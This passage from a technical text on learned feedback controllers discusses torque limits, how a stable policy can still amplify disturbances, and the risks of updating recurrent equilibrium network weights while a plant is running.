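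Limited actuators are a more serious obstacle. No policy can stabilize the torque-limited pendulum globally, so it has no global base controller and the theorems do not apply. The designer could treat the torque limit as a model error, but the proof would then hold only in a region that the loop provably never leaves. Methods that train first and verify afterwards, such as the one in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, can include the torque limit directly.

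### Stability without performance

A stable policy can still perform badly. In the scalar example with $g = 100$, a constant disturbance leaves the state at $-198$ times the disturbance, compared with 2 times under the base controller alone. Limiting the gain of $\mathcal Q$ limits this amplification, but it may also exclude the best policy.

With direct parameterization, the designer can start training at $\mathcal Q = 0$, where the policy equals the base controller, and keep the best policy found. The result is then at least as good as the base controller on the simulated reward. Training can still end at a poor local optimum, because direct parameterization does not make the reward convex.

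Updating the weights while the plant is running requires more care. If the model is exact and $\mathcal Q$ has no memory and a bounded gain, its weights can change at every step without destabilizing the loop. If $\mathcal Q$ has internal states, switching between two contracting networks can make the states grow, as with the two alternating matrices in the previous section. The formula for RENs does not prevent this, because it normally gives each network its own Lyapunov matrix.
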